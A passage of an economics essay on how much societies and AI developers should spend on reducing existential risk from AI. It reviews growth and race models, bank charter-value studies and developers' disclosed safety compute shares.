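The share has therefore risen slightly but remains close to zero. Rising wealth is an unlikely cause, because average world income grew by well under a quarter between 2020 and 2025. More likely, the share rose because AI improved quickly and more people came to think it dangerous. In the growth model, a higher hazard also justifies more spending, so the increase is compatible with the theory but provides little evidence about γ. Philanthropic spending also depends heavily on a few people. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Most billionaires have not made the same choice, so wealth alone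 does not explain the couple's giving.

### Why familiar dangers may be a poor guide

Shulman and Thornley, relying mainly on Ord's estimates, put the average American's risk of dying in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster at about 1 per cent over the next decade, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. Yet the American road safety agency alone has a budget of more than $1 billion a year, and drivers also pay for airbags and better brakes. People do not automatically spend as much to avoid a catastrophe as they would to avoid an ordinary accident, even when the catastrophe is at least as likely.

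The value of a statistical life can still be relevant, because a policy that slightly lowers the chance of catastrophe slightly lowers everyone's risk of death. But the OECD notes that the value applies only to small changes in risk. It does not measure how much people would give up to prevent the loss of everyone at once, including all later generations.

A driver who buys a safer car gets most of the benefit, and a city's residents benefit when it cleans its air. But when a country reduces the risk of a global catastrophe, most of the benefit goes to others. Data on health care and car safety therefore cannot test whether societies would spend enough on safety that mostly benefits others. Jones mentions that such spillovers may matter particularly for existential risks, but sets them aside and assumes an ideal allocation.

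People also learn about ordinary dangers from experience. Costa and Kahn could estimate how much extra pay workers demanded for risky jobs because men died in those jobs every year, and their method assumes that workers knew the risk. Shulman and Thornley point out that no catastrophe has killed five billion people, so nobody can calculate the risk from past frequencies. Voters who have never seen a danger may not ask for protection from it, however rich they are. A smaller catastrophe might change that, but the OECD found no sign that COVID-19 altered the value people place on avoiding death.

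Carbon dioxide is probably a better guide to existential risk than smoke. Its harm is spread across the world and falls largely on later generations, so most of those who benefit from a cut in emissions live outside the country that pays for it. Rich countries began to reduce their emissions only decades after scientists warned of the danger, and partly because clean energy became cheap. With an existential risk, a response that late might come after the catastrophe.

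## How much do these models say should be spent on AI risk now?

Economists can use the value people place on their own lives to calculate how much they should spend on safety, rather than how much they do spend. Charles Jones has applied this approach to AI in two papers. In one, he asks how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking to get the benefits of AI. In the other, he assumes that somebody will develop AI anyway and asks how much to spend on making it safer.

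### Growth against extinction

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10 per cent a year but brings a 1 per cent hazard of human extinction each year. A planner decides how many years to run it. To keep the arithmetic simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and the survivors then consume the same amount for ever. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

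hazard × (value of a life-year relative to consumption) < growth rate.

He values a year of life at $250,000, about six times an American's yearly consumption. The risk is therefore equivalent to losing 6 per cent of consumption, while the growth adds 10 per cent, so the planner switches the AI on. The planner stops using it once rising consumption has pushed the value of a year of life up to 10 times yearly consumption.

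When γ is 1, the ratio rises with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption must grow 55-fold to raise the ratio from 6 to 10. That takes 40 years, and the planner accepts a 33 per cent chance of extinction. When γ is 2, the ratio reaches 10 once consumption has grown by 57 per cent, so the planner stops after four and a half years, having accepted a 4 per cent risk. The hazard matters just as much. At 2 per cent a year, the risk costs 12 per cent of consumption from the start, and the planner never switches the AI on, even when γ is 1.

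In a second, fuller model, the economy grows at 2 per cent a year without AI, and the risk comes only once, when society adopts AI. The table shows the highest one-time risk the planner should accept.

| What AI brings | γ just above 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Unlimited consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
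| Unlimited consumption and half the death rate | 95% | 30% | 27% |

With γ at 2, unlimited consumption is hardly better than 10 per cent growth, because Americans have already reached six sevenths of the ceiling on wellbeing. After discounting, ordinary growth would deliver half of the remaining seventh. AI could therefore add a fourteenth of the ceiling, the 7.1 per cent in the table.

Longer lives avoid this ceiling because they add more years instead of making each year richer. In the model, the planner discounts the future at 2 per cent a year, half of which reflects the 1 per cent of people who die each year. If AI halves the death rate, the discount rate falls to 1.5 per cent and a steady stream of wellbeing becomes worth a third more. The planner would accept up to a 25 per cent risk of extinction for this gain alone, since a 75 per cent chance of four thirds of the original value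 is worth the same as the original value for certain. Jones writes that deaths from disease and deaths from an existential catastrophe are "in the same units".

The mortality result depends on debatable assumptions. The planner treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, and Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree. The birth rate also stays the same, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster for ever. When the planner gives more weight to the future, the acceptable risk rises above 90 per cent, because so many future people would enjoy the longer lives.

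The choice is also all or nothing, with no option to delay. Suppose a five-year delay would halve a 25 per cent risk of extinction. About 5 per cent of people would die in the meantime, some of whom AI might have saved, but the risk to everyone else would fall by 12.5 percentage points. Jones accepts that waiting until safety research has lowered the risk may be best. An online extension of the paper, *‘The AI Dilemma’: An Extension for EAs*, allows for a pause, and pausing is best in some of its corrected calculations. Trammell and Aschenbrenner, however, object that stagnation is not safe either. If AI would reduce other existential risks, society should accept more risk from AI itself.

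The low figures in the table also require γ to be well above 1. Lashkari points out in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, a set of slides on Jones's work, that the usual estimates of how the value of a statistical life changes with income imply a γ of only 0.3 to 0.8. With γ at 0.5 in the first model, the ratio falls from 6 towards 2 as people get richer, so the planner never stops and accepts a risk arbitrarily close to certainty. Jones finds it unappealing that a γ of 1 or less would justify almost any gamble for unlimited consumption. Many people will share that reaction, but it does not provide an estimate of γ.

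### The comparison with Covid

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) begins by comparing AI risk with the Covid pandemic. The United States lost nearly 4 per cent of GDP as people cut back their activity to avoid a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. If 4 per cent of GDP was a reasonable price for protection from Covid, spending a similar share to reduce AI risk might be reasonable too.

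He does not insist on the comparison. The pandemic was short, and nobody has shown that 4 per cent was the right amount. In 2020 he, Robert Hall and Peter Klenow calculated that Americans would be willing to give up 28 per cent of GDP to avoid a disease that would kill 0.44 per cent of them. We also can't tell from the death toll how much the lost output reduced the risk, because the 1.3 million American deaths occurred despite the precautions.

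Lashkari adds that Covid had known victims and well-defined costs, whereas the risk from AI is more speculative and it is less clear what the money would buy. He also suggests a comparison with climate change, and puts American spending on preventing it at 0.6 to 1.2 per cent, apparently of GDP. He doubts the survey of researchers because people answer questions about small probabilities badly and the wording can influence their answers.

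Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, prefers to compare AI with asteroids rather than the pandemic, because no country can keep protection from extinction to itself. In the pandemic, people who stayed at home mostly protected themselves, and governments could vaccinate their own citizens first. She estimates that the United States has spent at most $3 billion on asteroid defence, and guesses that this has halved the risk of a devastating impact. Over ten years, that lowers the average American's risk of death by about one in 80,000, at a cost of about $0.75 million for each American life saved, compared with Jones's benchmark of $7.5 million. Voters may care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths, or they may find such small probabilities hard to judge. Chevalier still considers Jones's central conclusion, that society should invest significantly in reducing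 the risk from AI, almost beyond dispute.

### The formula

In the 2025 model, a society has income y, spends x on reducing the risk from AI and consumes the rest, c. The risk arises once, at the end of the period, with probability δ(x). Those who survive enjoy the rest of their lives, which are worth V after discounting.

The last dollar of safety spending costs u′(c), the marginal utility of consumption. It lowers the risk by −δ′(x) and so gains −δ′(x)V. At the best level of spending, the two are equal:

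u′(c) = −δ′(x)V.

Multiplying both sides by x and dividing by u′(c)c gives

x/c = (−δ′(x)x/δ(x)) × δ(x) × V/(u′(c)c).

If s is the share of income that goes to safety, x/c is the same as s/(1 − s). Therefore

s/(1 − s) = (effectiveness of spending) × (risk) × (value of life relative to consumption).

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by one per cent. For the value of life, Jones divides $10 million, a standard figure in American regulation, by yearly consumption of $56,000 per person, which gives about 180. He guesses that the effectiveness is at least 0.01 and takes 1 per cent as a reasonable figure for the risk. The result is

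0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

In slides from July 2025, Jones reaches the same 1.8 per cent with ten times the effectiveness and a tenth of the risk. Neither pair of numbers is based on data.

He presents 1.8 per cent as a minimum share of GDP, but this overstates the result in two ways. First, 180 is a number of years' consumption and the risk arises only once, so the result is 1.8 per cent of a single year's income in total. Spread over ten years, that is 0.18 per cent a year, or roughly $55 billion a year for the United States. Second, the formula holds only if some spending is worthwhile. When a society spends almost nothing, increasing that spending by one per cent achieves very little, so the effectiveness is close to zero. To assume that it is at least 0.01 is therefore to assume already that the society should spend something.

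### Ten years of safety for the price of one

To get a more exact answer, Jones has to specify how the risk responds to spending. In his baseline, AI brings a 1 per cent risk of extinction in ten years' time. Safety spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it, lowering it from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent. He sets γ to 2. An American aged 40 has 40 years left now but will have only 30 when the risk arrives, so after discounting, a life is worth about 120 times a year's consumption. The planner cares only about people alive today.

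On these assumptions, he finds that society should spend 15.8 per cent of GDP on AI safety every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67 per cent.

His own figures contradict this. Ten years of such spending would cost 1.58 years' GDP. Removing the whole avoidable half of the risk is worth only 0.5 per cent of 120 years' GDP, or 0.6 years' GDP, and the spending would remove only two thirds of that half. The calculation in the March 2025 version includes the safety gained from ten years of spending but only one year of lost consumption.

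The next table gives the published shares beside the results of the same equation with every year's cost included.

| Change from the baseline | Published share of GDP per year | Share with every year's cost included |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0 |
| Risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| Spending can remove 20% of the risk at most | 5.9% | 0 |
| Spending can remove 80% of the risk at most | 20.8% | 0 |
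| A year's GDP removes 20% of the avoidable risk | 7.2% | 0 |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the avoidable risk | 12.5% | 0 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% | 0 |
| A life is worth $15 million | 20.2% | 0 |
| The risk arrives in 5 years | 16.9% | 0 |
| The risk arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0 |
| The planner also values a future generation | 29.5% | 2.7% |

In the last row, the planner also cares about one future generation as large as the present population, whose members each have twice as much to lose as an American aged 40. This triples the value of survival.

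Jones also ran 10 million simulations with varying assumptions, including a risk drawn from anywhere between 0 and 2 per cent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP. It was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs and zero in 33 per cent. A rough calculation suggests that zero would be best in about five sixths of the runs if every year's cost were included.

The corrected share becomes large again if the risk is higher. With a 5 per cent risk, the lower of the two survey medians, it is 8.3 per cent of GDP a year, and with a 10 per cent risk it is 15.8 per cent. Jones chose a 1 per cent risk to be cautious, but his published shares are about right for someone who believes the risk is 10 per cent.

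In the published chapter, Jones again writes that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year can be justified in most of the cases he considers. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, he said the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". That may well be true, since governments and philanthropists spend only hundreds of millions of dollars a year on AI safety, but the baseline calculation does not establish it.

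### When is it best to spend nothing?

Society should spend nothing if even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. In Jones's baseline, spending the first 1 per cent of a year's GDP lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.0035 percentage points. Multiplying by 120 gives a benefit of 0.42 per cent of a year's GDP, or 42 cents for each dollar spent, and further spending buys even less safety per dollar.

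If nothing else changes, the first dollar spent on safety breaks even when the risk is about 2.4 per cent. More effective spending would also raise that dollar's return. If spending a year's GDP removed 80 per cent of the avoidable risk instead of 50 per cent, the first dollar would buy 98 cents' worth of safety, which is just short of breaking even, so that row of the table shows zero.

If only one year's cost is counted, the first dollar seems to buy more than four dollars' worth of safety, so Jones finds that spending nothing is best only in fairly extreme cases, such as when the risk is 0.1 per cent or spending is a fifth as effective.

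### Why the growth model gives no sacrifice yet

In the simulation by Trammell and Aschenbrenner, the planner faces a similar risk over the next ten years but gives up nothing for safety until 2049, compared with 15.8 per cent in Jones's model. Both models assume a γ above 1, and nearly all of the difference between their results disappears when Jones's planner pays for all ten years.

| | AI model, baseline | Growth simulation in 2024 |
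|---|---|---|
| Risk over the next ten years | 1% | about 1.1% |
| Fall in this risk if people give up 1% of consumption for ten years | 0.035 percentage points | 0.022 percentage points |
| Value of survival, in years of consumption | about 120 | over 200 |
| Safety bought by the first dollar | $0.42 | just under $0.50 |

The near agreement in the last row is partly coincidence. Safety spending achieves more in Jones's model, but survival is worth less because his planner counts only the remaining lifetimes of people now alive, not the whole future of civilisation.

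The models still differ in when the spending has to happen. In the simulation, the planner can start later and loses little by waiting. In Jones's model, the risk comes once, at the end of the decade, and safety spending after that is too late. Jones's timing is more realistic if AI is dangerous mainly during a short transition. But if the risk over the next ten years is 5 per cent, the first dollar buys about two dollars' worth of safety in either model, so both planners would start spending now.

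### How much would the money achieve?

Shulman and Thornley argue for spending more on preventing catastrophes by using the cost-benefit analysis that governments already apply to ordinary dangers. They give future generations no special weight because they think doing so could justify too much. If trillions of people might live later, even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction could justify extreme sacrifices today, which a democratic government cannot ask of its voters.

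If spending $400 billion reduced the risk by 0.1 percentage points, as they expect, it would save the equivalent of 340,000 lives in a US population of 340 million, at about $1.2 million each. American regulators routinely approve safety measures that cost several times as much per life. This calculation excludes the benefits to other countries and later generations.

Jones also leaves future generations out of his baseline, yet with the costs corrected, optimal spending in his model is zero. The two analyses differ mainly in how much they expect spending to reduce the risk. In Jones's baseline, $400 billion (about 1.3 per cent of a year's American GDP) would lower it by less than 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect a reduction more than twenty times as large from the same sum, but their estimate covers nuclear war and pandemics as well as AI, and some of the best opportunities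 to reduce risk may be in those two areas.

Neither figure rests on much evidence. But in Jones's equation the first billion dollars buys hardly more safety than the hundredth, whereas in most fields people start with the cheapest and most useful measures. So little money goes to AI safety that some cheap measures are probably still available, so his baseline probably underestimates how much safety the first few billion dollars would buy. It may not underestimate the effect of the several hundred billion a year that he recommends.

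A break-even calculation requires no guess about how spending reduces risk. In slides from August 2025, Jones says spending a third of 1 per cent of American GDP, or about $100 billion a year, is straightforward to justify. Over ten years, that would cost each American about $2,900. If a life is worth $7.5 million, the spending breaks even if it lowers the risk of extinction by 0.04 percentage points, for instance from 1 per cent to 0.96 per cent. Spending 1 per cent of GDP a year would have to lower the risk by about 0.12 points to break even.

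Safety researchers could hardly spend such sums quickly, but the cost of safety also includes what people lose by developing AI more slowly. Lashkari observes that most proposals for reducing the risk would affect the development of AI itself, so it is hard to separate how much to spend on safety from how fast to develop AI. If a rule delayed a profitable but dangerous system by a year, the lost output would count as spending in Jones's model, although it would not appear in any safety budget.

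## Does the argument carry over from a society to an AI company?

The calculations so far assume that safety spending is chosen by a planner who takes into account the lives of a whole population. In practice, AI companies decide how much of their money, staff and computing power goes to safety, and they answer to their owners. Whether a company spends a larger share on safety as it grows richer depends on what its owners want more money for.

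### Revenue is not consumption

The wealth effect works because people value extra consumption less as they consume more, but revenue is different. A company pays most of its revenue out in wages, rent and computing costs, and its shareholders divide the rest. Most shareholders hold many other investments, so one company's profits are a small part of their wealth. If those profits double, the last dollar is worth about as much to them as the first.

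In the growth model's terms, an owner like this has a γ of zero. The value of a life-year relative to consumption is then 1 − 1/c, which never rises above 1. So a year of the company's existence is worth about a year's profit, whether that profit is $1 billion or $100 billion.

A simple case, with invented numbers, shows what follows. A company has revenue R this year and a future worth V to its owners. It gives a share s of its revenue to safety, and with probability δ(s) a disaster destroys V. The owners want to maximise

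(1 − s)R + (1 − δ(s))V.

Raising the share slightly costs them that fraction of R and saves V times the fall in risk. At the best share the two are equal:

−δ′(s) = R/V.

Only the ratio of V to R matters. If revenue and valuation both grow tenfold, the best share does not move.

Suppose the risk is 1 per cent with no safety work, and spending 5 per cent of revenue on safety halves it, 10 per cent cuts it to a third, and so on. The best share of revenue to spend on safety is then 5 per cent for a company worth 20 times its revenue, 10 per cent at 45 times, about 2 per cent at 10 times, and zero at 5 times or less. Young companies tend to have high ratios because investors expect growth. When that growth comes, revenue usually rises faster than the valuation, so in this example the company would cut the share it spends on safety as it became rich.

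The risk may instead depend on how many dollars the company spends on safety. A test for dangerous capabilities costs about the same whether a model has a million users or a billion. Suppose $1 billion of safety spending halves the risk, $2 billion cuts it to a third of its original level, and the company is always worth 20 times its revenue.

| Revenue | Value of the company | Best safety spending | Share of revenue | Remaining risk |
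|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $100 billion | 0 | 0 | 1% |
| $20 billion | $400 billion | $1 billion | 5% | 0.5% |
| $80 billion | $1.6 trillion | $3 billion | 3.8% | 0.25% |
| $320 billion | $6.4 trillion | $7 billion | 2.2% | 0.125% |

The company's safety spending keeps rising, but the share of revenue it spends on safety rises only at first. The share then falls because, once the company has bought the most useful measures, its revenue grows faster than its need for more of them. This is harmless here because the risk falls too, but it would not be if larger companies built more dangerous models. If the cost of halving the risk grew in step with revenue, the best share would stay at 5 per cent.

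The owners also count only their own loss. Jones uses a value of $10 million per life, which makes 340 million American lives worth $3,400 trillion. Lowering the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points is therefore worth $3.4 trillion to Americans, but only $1 billion to the owners of a company worth $1 trillion.

### Founders and missions

Unlike the shareholder in this example, a founder who controls a company may care about staying alive at least as much as about profit, in which case the wealth effect could be very strong. With γ at 2, Jones's figures imply that life is just worth living at a consumption of about $8,000 a year. A founder who consumes $8 million a year would then give up half of it to avoid a one-in-a-thousand risk of losing that year of life. Few rich people behave like that, so either γ is lower for them or they want things that money buys less directly, such as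 power, fame or a place in history. Nothing suggests that people tire of these as quickly as they tire of extra consumption.

A nonprofit that controls a company has no use for profit except to pursue its mission. If the mission is safety, extra revenue gives it more to spend, and the share spent on safety could rise substantially. But if its leaders believe that they must build the technology first to make it safe, the extra revenue will go into research on stronger models.

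Employees also have preferences, and those whose shares have made them rich can afford to act on them. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 over safety and now runs the AI Futures Project. He told Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, that people inside the companies keep asking themselves whether they should stop, but so far they have mostly carried on.

### What banks had to lose

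A company that expects large future profits has more to lose from a disaster, and economists have tested whether this makes companies careful. The best-known evidence comes from American banks. Deposit insurance encourages banks to take risks, because the owners keep the gains while the insurer covers much of the loss. But a bank that expects years of good profits has a reason to avoid those risks, since it would lose the profits if it failed. Economists call the value of these expected profits the bank's charter value or franchise value.

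Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, used this idea to explain why American banks ran into trouble in the 1980s, after decades in which deposit insurance had worked well. Growing competition had reduced their charter values, and he argued that banks responded by buying riskier assets and holding less capital against losses. In a working paper of the same name, Keeley (1988) tested the hypothesis on data from 1970 to 1986 for 85 large bank holding companies.

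Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan (*Banks with Something to Lose*, 1996) extended the test to 1986–94, using more than 100 bank holding companies. They measured franchise value as the amount by which a bank's market value exceeded the cost of replacing its assets, and risk by how much its share price moved from week to week. A bank whose franchise was worth 5 per cent of its assets was about 18 per cent less risky than a similar bank with no franchise value. The estimate was somewhat smaller when they followed the same banks over time.

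This is evidence that companies protect what they stand to lose, but it does not support a wealth effect, because franchise value here is a ratio, like V/R in the example above. A bank's size corresponds more closely to wealth, and in Demsetz and colleagues' main estimates, larger banks were not reliably safer than smaller ones.

The safer banks reduced their risk by holding more capital and spreading their loans across more kinds of borrower, but they did not lend less or move away from risky commercial loans. They chose the protections that interfered least with their business. An AI company with a great deal to lose might likewise pay for better security and more testing while training new models as fast as before.

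The effect may not last, either. Furlong and Kwan (2005), in *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking*, studied 1986 to 2003 and found that charter value restrained banks' risk-taking less in the later part of the period, although charter values had risen substantially. They think that larger capital cushions, stricter supervision and investor pressure had partly replaced charter value as a restraint on risk.

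A more basic weakness in the comparison with AI is that an AI company may lose its franchise if its caution lets a rival overtake it, whereas a cautious bank usually keeps its franchise.

### Customers and governments

A hospital or an airline will pay more for a model that does not invent facts or delete files. Work that makes models reliable can therefore pay for itself, and a company will do more of it as it wins more demanding customers. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) accepts that fierce competition should lead companies to invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident. But it argues that AI companies neglect the forward-looking research needed to find and prevent rare catastrophes, and cites reports that leading firms have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities.

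A customer who pays extra for a reliable model gets the reliability, but one who pays to lower the risk of extinction shares the benefit with eight billion people who paid nothing. Safety spending is also hard to measure because some of it overlaps with spending on product quality. If a company trains its model to follow instructions better, it can describe the work as safety or as product development.

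Governments can make companies spend more on safety than their customers would pay for. Voters may demand stricter rules as they grow richer, in which case the share of its spending that a company devotes to safety would depend on how rich its country was. A struggling developer would face the same rules as a profitable one. Courts can have a similar effect by making companies pay for the harm they cause, but a company cannot pay out more than it is worth, and nobody would be left to sue after an existential catastrophe.

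The main recent American agreement requires less than this. On 29 September 2026, five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, points out that the accord contains no penalties and no limit on how fast they develop AI. It also lets them choose how much computing power goes to safety research.

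### When safety costs the lead

The rewards for speed grow as AI companies grow. Mills reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at valuations of several trillion dollars, and would need ever better models to justify those valuations. Goldman Sachs expects more than $7 trillion of spending on expanding AI over five years. The companies need to earn a return on that money, and their customers can switch to cheaper models that anyone can download and run.

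In the earlier example, the company keeps V unless a disaster happens, but in a race it has to win V first. Suppose three companies have equal chances, and spending 1 per cent of revenue on safety lowers one company's chance of winning from 33.3 to 33.2 per cent, a relative fall of 0.3 per cent. With the numbers used above, the same spending cuts the risk of disaster from 1 to 0.83 per cent, which makes the company only about 0.17 per cent more likely to keep its prize. This gain is smaller than the loss, so the company does best to spend nothing on safety. A bigger prize doesn't change this, because it raises the value of winning and of avoiding disaster in the same proportion.

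The same tension appears in Gan's racing model, in which three developers choose how much computing power to devote to research on stronger models, and a catastrophe caused by any of them destroys the prize for all. When they race, they get through the dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months and the risk would be 4.1 per cent, so the companies would gain from slowing down together. If only one slows down, its rivals slow down only partly, and the risk falls much less.

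Gan attributes most of the haste to the contest between developers. At the racing speed, another month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard by 0.083. A developer that only wanted its profits early, and counted only its own share of the danger, would accept the delay for a reduction of 0.0075. The wish to beat rivals must explain the difference. But Gan assumed the racing speed and then calculated how strong the contest must be to produce it, so this result follows from the assumption, not from data on how companies behave.

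Even if a rule forced all three developers to put 25 per cent of their computing power into safety, five times the assumed share, the risk in this race would still be 53.6 per cent.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Giving every firm more resources always brings artificial general intelligence sooner, but the effect on the risk of doom depends on how many firms there are. Each firm expects to gain from the technology's arrival until the number of firms passes a critical level, after which they expect to lose but race anyway, because a catastrophe caused by a rival would hurt them whether or not they took part. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, extra resources may improve safety when there are few firms, because they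 can then put more into both speed and safety. Adding firms reduces safety, because each puts a larger share of its resources into speed.

Wealth can therefore raise safety in a race, but for a different reason than in the growth models. These firms do not value an extra dollar less as they get richer, and the result depends on market structure.

Economists disagree about whether more rivals make a race more dangerous. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) presents an earlier model in which players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens all of them if it passes an unknown threshold. Adding players makes everyone less reckless, and most of the danger comes from having a second competitor. Only the most reckless player determines which levels of activity can last. If that is right, a company that became rich and careful would do little good while one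 reckless rival remained.

### Who should give up computing power for safety?

A regulator could take the choice away from the companies. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, asks what a regulator should order a single developer to do during the same 18 months. At full speed, the developer puts 50 per cent of its computing power into research on stronger models, 5 per cent into safety research and 45 per cent into serving customers. The regulator wants to minimise the risk of catastrophe, but may not delay any advance by more than a year or cut customers' services too much. In the main case, customers can lose up to about two months' worth of their normal services over the period.

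Extra computing power for safety has to come from customers or from capability research (research on stronger models). Taking it from customers makes their service worse but doesn't delay new models. Taking it from capability research slows progress, which gives safety researchers longer to learn before each new level of capability but also exposes the world for longer to the models that already exist. In Gan's central case, a unit of computing power moved to safety from capability research lowers the hazard by 25 per cent more than a unit taken from customers.

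Slowing capability research also hurts customers, however. When the 18 months are over, the developer can serve them with the half of its computing power that research had used, and slower research delays that gain. Whether computing power for safety should come from customers or from research therefore depends on how much of the freed computing power customers can use. Taking it from customers does less harm if they would receive more than 63.5 per cent of all computing power afterwards, but below that funding threshold capability research should contribute too.

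The threshold is sensitive to the assumptions. It rises to 240 per cent, which means that capability research should always contribute, if customers' benefit from extra service diminishes faster than Gan assumes, and falls to 43 per cent if it diminishes more slowly. It also rises when the regulator can take more from customers, because each further cut hurts them more. And capability research becomes the cheaper source in every case once it takes more than about 64 per cent of computing power. Gan calculates from Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing that at least 73 per cent of its spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than paying customers, and concludes that extra safety work there should come out of capability research. (The 73 per cent includes free users and internal use, so the true research share could be below 64 per cent.)

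The filing also describes Anthropic as "first and foremost a research lab" and reports that demand for its computing power has historically exceeded supply. Gan infers that the company turns away revenue to keep computing power in research. If so, it gives up some current income, but mostly for research that makes its models more capable.

### Safety early or safety later?

The regulator also has to decide when to do the safety research. The table gives the results when customers provide all the extra computing power and new models arrive on time.

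| Safety share of computing power | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| 25.8% for about a year, then 5% | 52.1% |
| More than a third at first, falling in steps to 5% by about month 15 | 51.0% |

Customers lose the same amount under all three safer plans. Concentrating the work early lowers the risk by almost 7 percentage points more than spreading it evenly. If the risk at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, the best of these plans lowers it to about 14 per cent. These figures depend on the AI Futures Project's guesses about the danger, including that strict regulation, with outside assessors and a government cap on risk, would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 per cent. Gan added the assumption that a year's pause at the start, with safety research continuing, would have the same effect. The benefit of starting early is more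 robust than the exact figures.

This path is the opposite of the one in the growth models, where the safety share rises as society gets richer. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a sacrifice protects people only while they keep making it, so a poor society has little reason to start before the danger is large. In Gan's model, safety research produces knowledge that lowers the hazard at every later stage. The danger also ends after the 18 months, so knowledge gained near the end has little time to reduce it.

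The developer has another reason to start safety research early. Its computing power doubles every six months and its models improve, so a given share of computing power could do far more for customers at the end of the first year than at the start. Yet Gan assumes that how much safety researchers learn depends on their share of computing power, not the amount. They therefore learn no more from the same share in month 12 than in month 1, but customers give up much more. If learning also improved with the amount of computing power, this reason for starting early would weaken or disappear.

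In the growth models, rising wealth makes it easier to give up consumption for safety. Gan's model has no such effect, because its regulator gives a unit of service the same weight at every date, however much output has grown. Gan acknowledges that the safety share might move differently if customers valued extra service less as they received more.

A company on Gan's path would devote a falling share of its computing power to safety as that computing power, and presumably its revenue, multiplied. The share would start at more than a third, and its fall would not be a sign of neglect. A growing developer whose safety share fell from 5 per cent to 3 per cent would be following neither Gan's plan nor the growth models.

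## What have AI developers disclosed about their safety spending?

AI developers have published few figures on the share of their resources that goes to safety, which makes it hard to tell whether that share is rising or falling. The most informative figure comes from Anthropic, which reported that safety research took about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research and development (R&D) in one week of July 2026. OpenAI once promised safety a larger share of a much smaller stock of computing power. The figures for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are mainly outdated staff numbers.

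### Dollars, computing power and staff

The growth models measure safety by the consumption people give up for it. The nearest equivalent in a company is the total money it spends on safety, including researchers' pay, computing power, outside testing and security. But company accounts usually group costs by type, such as salaries and computing, so somebody has to decide which salaries count as safety spending. Accounts also leave out the sales a developer loses when it holds back a finished model for testing.

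Computing power is easier to check, because outsiders can count the machines that provide it. Anthropic calls it "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process", as Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. Measuring it misses work that needs few chips, such as protecting a model from theft or deciding whether it is safe to release.

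Staff counts include that work, but they depend on how a company organises its teams. Moving safety researchers into product teams lowers the count, even if they continue the same research. Staff counts also become less informative as AI does more of the work. By August 2026, Anthropic's model Claude led about 26 per cent of the company's AI R&D, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), by the Chinese news site IT之家. Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work from general instructions and people only supervise.

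The three measures can differ considerably for the same company. Suppose a developer employs 1,000 researchers at $1 million each and spends $4 billion on computing power for research. If 10 per cent of the researchers work on safety and use 5 per cent of the computing power, safety receives 6 per cent of the money. The share of money gets closer to the share of computing power as a developer spends more on computing power relative to staff.

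### Anthropic's 6 per cent

Anthropic published its figure on 17 September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a few days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to slow down together. The post proposes three measurements that other developers could copy: how much AI R&D is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power.

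Anthropic examined its own use of computing power from 13 to 20 July. Safety research used about 6 per cent of the computing power that went to AI R&D. In the part of AI R&D that AI leads, the safety share was about 12 per cent, so it must have been below 6 per cent in the rest. One possible reason is that people still direct the largest training runs, which use a lot of computing power and would not count as safety research.

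Anthropic left out of the safety total any work that makes models both safer and more capable, as well as the computing power that runs safety classifiers, programs that check users' prompts and the model's answers for signs of misuse. The company therefore considers 6 per cent a conservative estimate. According to IT之家, it also cautions that safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a frontier model, so the share does not directly measure the company's overall effort on safety.

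That caution is reasonable. A researcher can learn a lot about how a model behaves with a small fraction of the chips that trained it, and a company that wanted to double its safety work might do better to hire people than to buy chips. But safety researchers may still have less computing power than they could use.

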